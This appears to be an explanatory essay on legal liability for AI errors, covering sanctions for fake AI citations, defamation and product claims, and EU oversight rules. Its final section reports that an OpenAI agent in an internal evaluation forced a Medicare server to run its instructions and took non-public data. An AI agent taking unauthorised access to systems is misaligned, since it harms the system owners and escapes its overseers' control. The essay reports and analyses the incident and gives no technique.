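American penalties for false AI citations have varied widely in 2026. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case, *Flycatcher*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. He filed two more documents with false citations after Judge Failla demanded an explanation. In February she found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem. The client therefore lost the case because of citations that the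 lawyer had a professional duty to check.

In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, also decided in October, a lawyer cited one invented case and withdrew it when challenged. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) reports that the judge found a breach of Rule 11 but imposed no penalty, because penalties under the rule are discretionary and need only deter repetition. In June the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court added that they might have received lighter penalties if they had disclosed their use of AI when they corrected the errors, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

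Judges can also rely on false AI output. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk in Mississippi used generative AI to draft an order that included a non-existent decision, invented passages of legislation and statements from fictitious people. The district court called the errors clerical. In October the Fifth Circuit blamed "the district court—or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for ignoring and manipulating the law. It set aside the resulting injunction and sent the case to another judge, and the remark about an AI agent made no difference to that remedy.

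Court decisions involving AI hallucinations are multiplying. Charlotin's database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 on 10 October, a 50% increase in under five months. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 14 dated from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions by 4 November.

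Most of these people were not lawyers, and most did not receive a severe penalty. In the United States, people representing themselves account for 885 of 1,492 entries, and only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. In Canada, 42% of the cases ended with a warning and another 35% with no recorded sanction. The totals don't show how often lawyers trust a model's invented cases, because nobody knows how many used AI and checked the results, or how many false citations went unnoticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking citations more carefully.

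Liability is easier to assign in the citation cases than in the hospital case. A lawyer can usually find out in minutes whether a decision exists, has the training and database access to check, and has promised the court that the filing is sound. Moffatt had made no such promise and had no better source than the airline. The doctor's position is between the lawyer's and Moffatt's. Her training and duties resemble the lawyer's, but checking a diagnosis can require a scan, a specialist and a night under observation, so a court can't simply apply to her the rule that lawyers must read the cases they cite.

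### Claims against developers

In June 2023 Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT, in summarizing a lawsuit, had falsely stated that he was accused of defrauding a gun-rights group and embezzling its money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Walters lost partly because the journalist who had requested the summary did not believe it, so it misled nobody. OpenAI had also warned users about errors, and Walters had shown neither negligence nor any loss. Air Canada, by contrast, lost its case partly because its chatbot's answer had misled a customer.

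In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no finding on whether the design was defective or caused the death. Other families have brought similar claims against OpenAI, beginning with *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025.

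Defamation cases raise a problem about the defendant's state of mind that the cases over a fare and a missed clot do not. Under American law, a public figure can win a defamation claim only by proving that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model knows nothing and nobody at the company saw the statement, then perhaps no one meets this test, however damaging the statement is.

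### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to assign liability without showing that an AI program has intentions. They assume that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, but that the programs act on people's behalf and create risks, as an employee might. They argue that the law should either treat a program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and require the people who design, maintain and use the program to meet an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Under both approaches, people and companies would be liable rather than the program.

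The law already uses both techniques. If someone knows that his action is substantially certain to cause an injury, the law treats him as having intended it, whatever he actually wanted. In negligence, a driver who did his best is still liable if a reasonable driver would have done better.

When a language model makes false statements about people, Ayres and Balkin compare it to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. They say its designers should choose training data carefully, filter harmful outputs, test the system, keep updating it and warn users. Each company, from the one that pretrains the model to the one that offers it to the public, would have duties that match its role. Users who publish an output would have to take reasonable steps to check it, though Ayres and Balkin accept that this duty could weaken if false outputs become rare. They also say that a warning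 does not excuse careless design, so under their approach OpenAI's warnings would not have been a complete defense to Walters's claim.

Ayres and Balkin anticipate the objection that the law has good reason to require proof of intention. Courts protect journalists who make honest mistakes about public figures, because fear of being sued might otherwise stop journalists from publishing true criticism. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. But a developer that had to pay for careless falsehoods about politicians might make its model refuse to discuss their real misconduct. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law protects readers no more than speakers, so readers' interests would not justify requiring proof of intention. This argument concerns existing doctrine and leaves open how much useful information readers would lose.

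Liability is harder to assign when everyone has been careful, as with the thoroughly tested agent system that reversed two blood-test results and cancelled a patient's treatment. If a nurse had done this, the hospital would have had to pay for her negligence. The system can't be negligent, and the hospital and vendor weren't negligent if they took reasonable care. The patient would receive nothing in a negligence claim because the hospital had replaced a nurse with software, so it matters here that the software is not a legal agent.

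Ayres and Balkin think people should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. That general principle would help this patient. Their approach to false statements leads to the same result in ordinary cases, but it would not help him because it requires only reasonable care in design. A legislature that followed the general principle would make the hospital liable whenever the same conduct by an employee would have been negligent.

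*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes the opposite view of the technology, citing experiments in which AI agents kept to goals and formed strategies. Gervais and Nay would let courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, and they apply this approach to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate the question of whether a system is a legal person from that of whose intention and responsibility the law should recognise. They accept that AI systems have no legal status and attribute the systems' conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users. Both proposals therefore hold people and institutions responsible for AI agents, although they disagree about whether the agents have anything like intentions.

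### Oversight and defective software in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency they may have to rely too much on the output. That awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in using AI. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provide most of what overseers need for a fair chance to catch an error, but the article doesn't require that they have enough time unless "support" includes it.

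These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The second group would probably include the diagnostic assistant. Even then, a breach leads mainly to fines and orders from regulators, and the article itself gives an injured patient no right to compensation.

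He can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. He would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. A vendor that knows doctors tend to accept its assistant's diagnoses would therefore struggle to argue that their acceptance was misuse. The patient whose blood tests the agent system reversed would also have a much better claim under the directive than in negligence.

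To deal with opacity, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume either one if he shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to someone else's contribution. A vendor sued in California can cut its share of the damages for pain by blaming the doctor, while one sued under the directive would have to pay the patient and then try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

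The directive leaves it unclear whether a chatbot's answers are covered. Its preamble says that information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. A diagnosis that software generates for one patient seems closer to the working of a device than to a chapter in a textbook, but a general chatbot's wrong answer about history may be closer to the textbook. The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, damage to property and destroyed data, so it would not cover what Moffatt overpaid for tickets.

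It does not help much against a hospital that misused a sound product. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the hospital's staffing or procedures must therefore rely on national law, which varies between member states.

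### The Australian Medicare portal

In the citation cases, a person read a model's output and chose to use it. No person made that choice when an AI agent that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI reported that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

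OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old runs, but did not tell the agency that operates the portal until 10 September. Its email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

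OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He called the breaches accidental but did not argue that the agent's independence excused the company. Much of his apology concerned the delay in notifying those affected, for which OpenAI's staff were responsible in the ordinary sense. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting them, and that it had learned to notify people sooner.

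Answering to a parliament is different from being liable in court. In a negligence claim, the government could point out that OpenAI had given internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. It would also have to prove a loss, such as the cost of investigating the breach and taking the portal offline. A prosecution would have to prove intention, which is the problem that concerns Ayres and Balkin. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. A court could not convict the agent, and it might find that no employee had the necessary intention.

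At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. A taskforce is examining whether the law suits systems of this kind. The government is also considering a duty to report security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.
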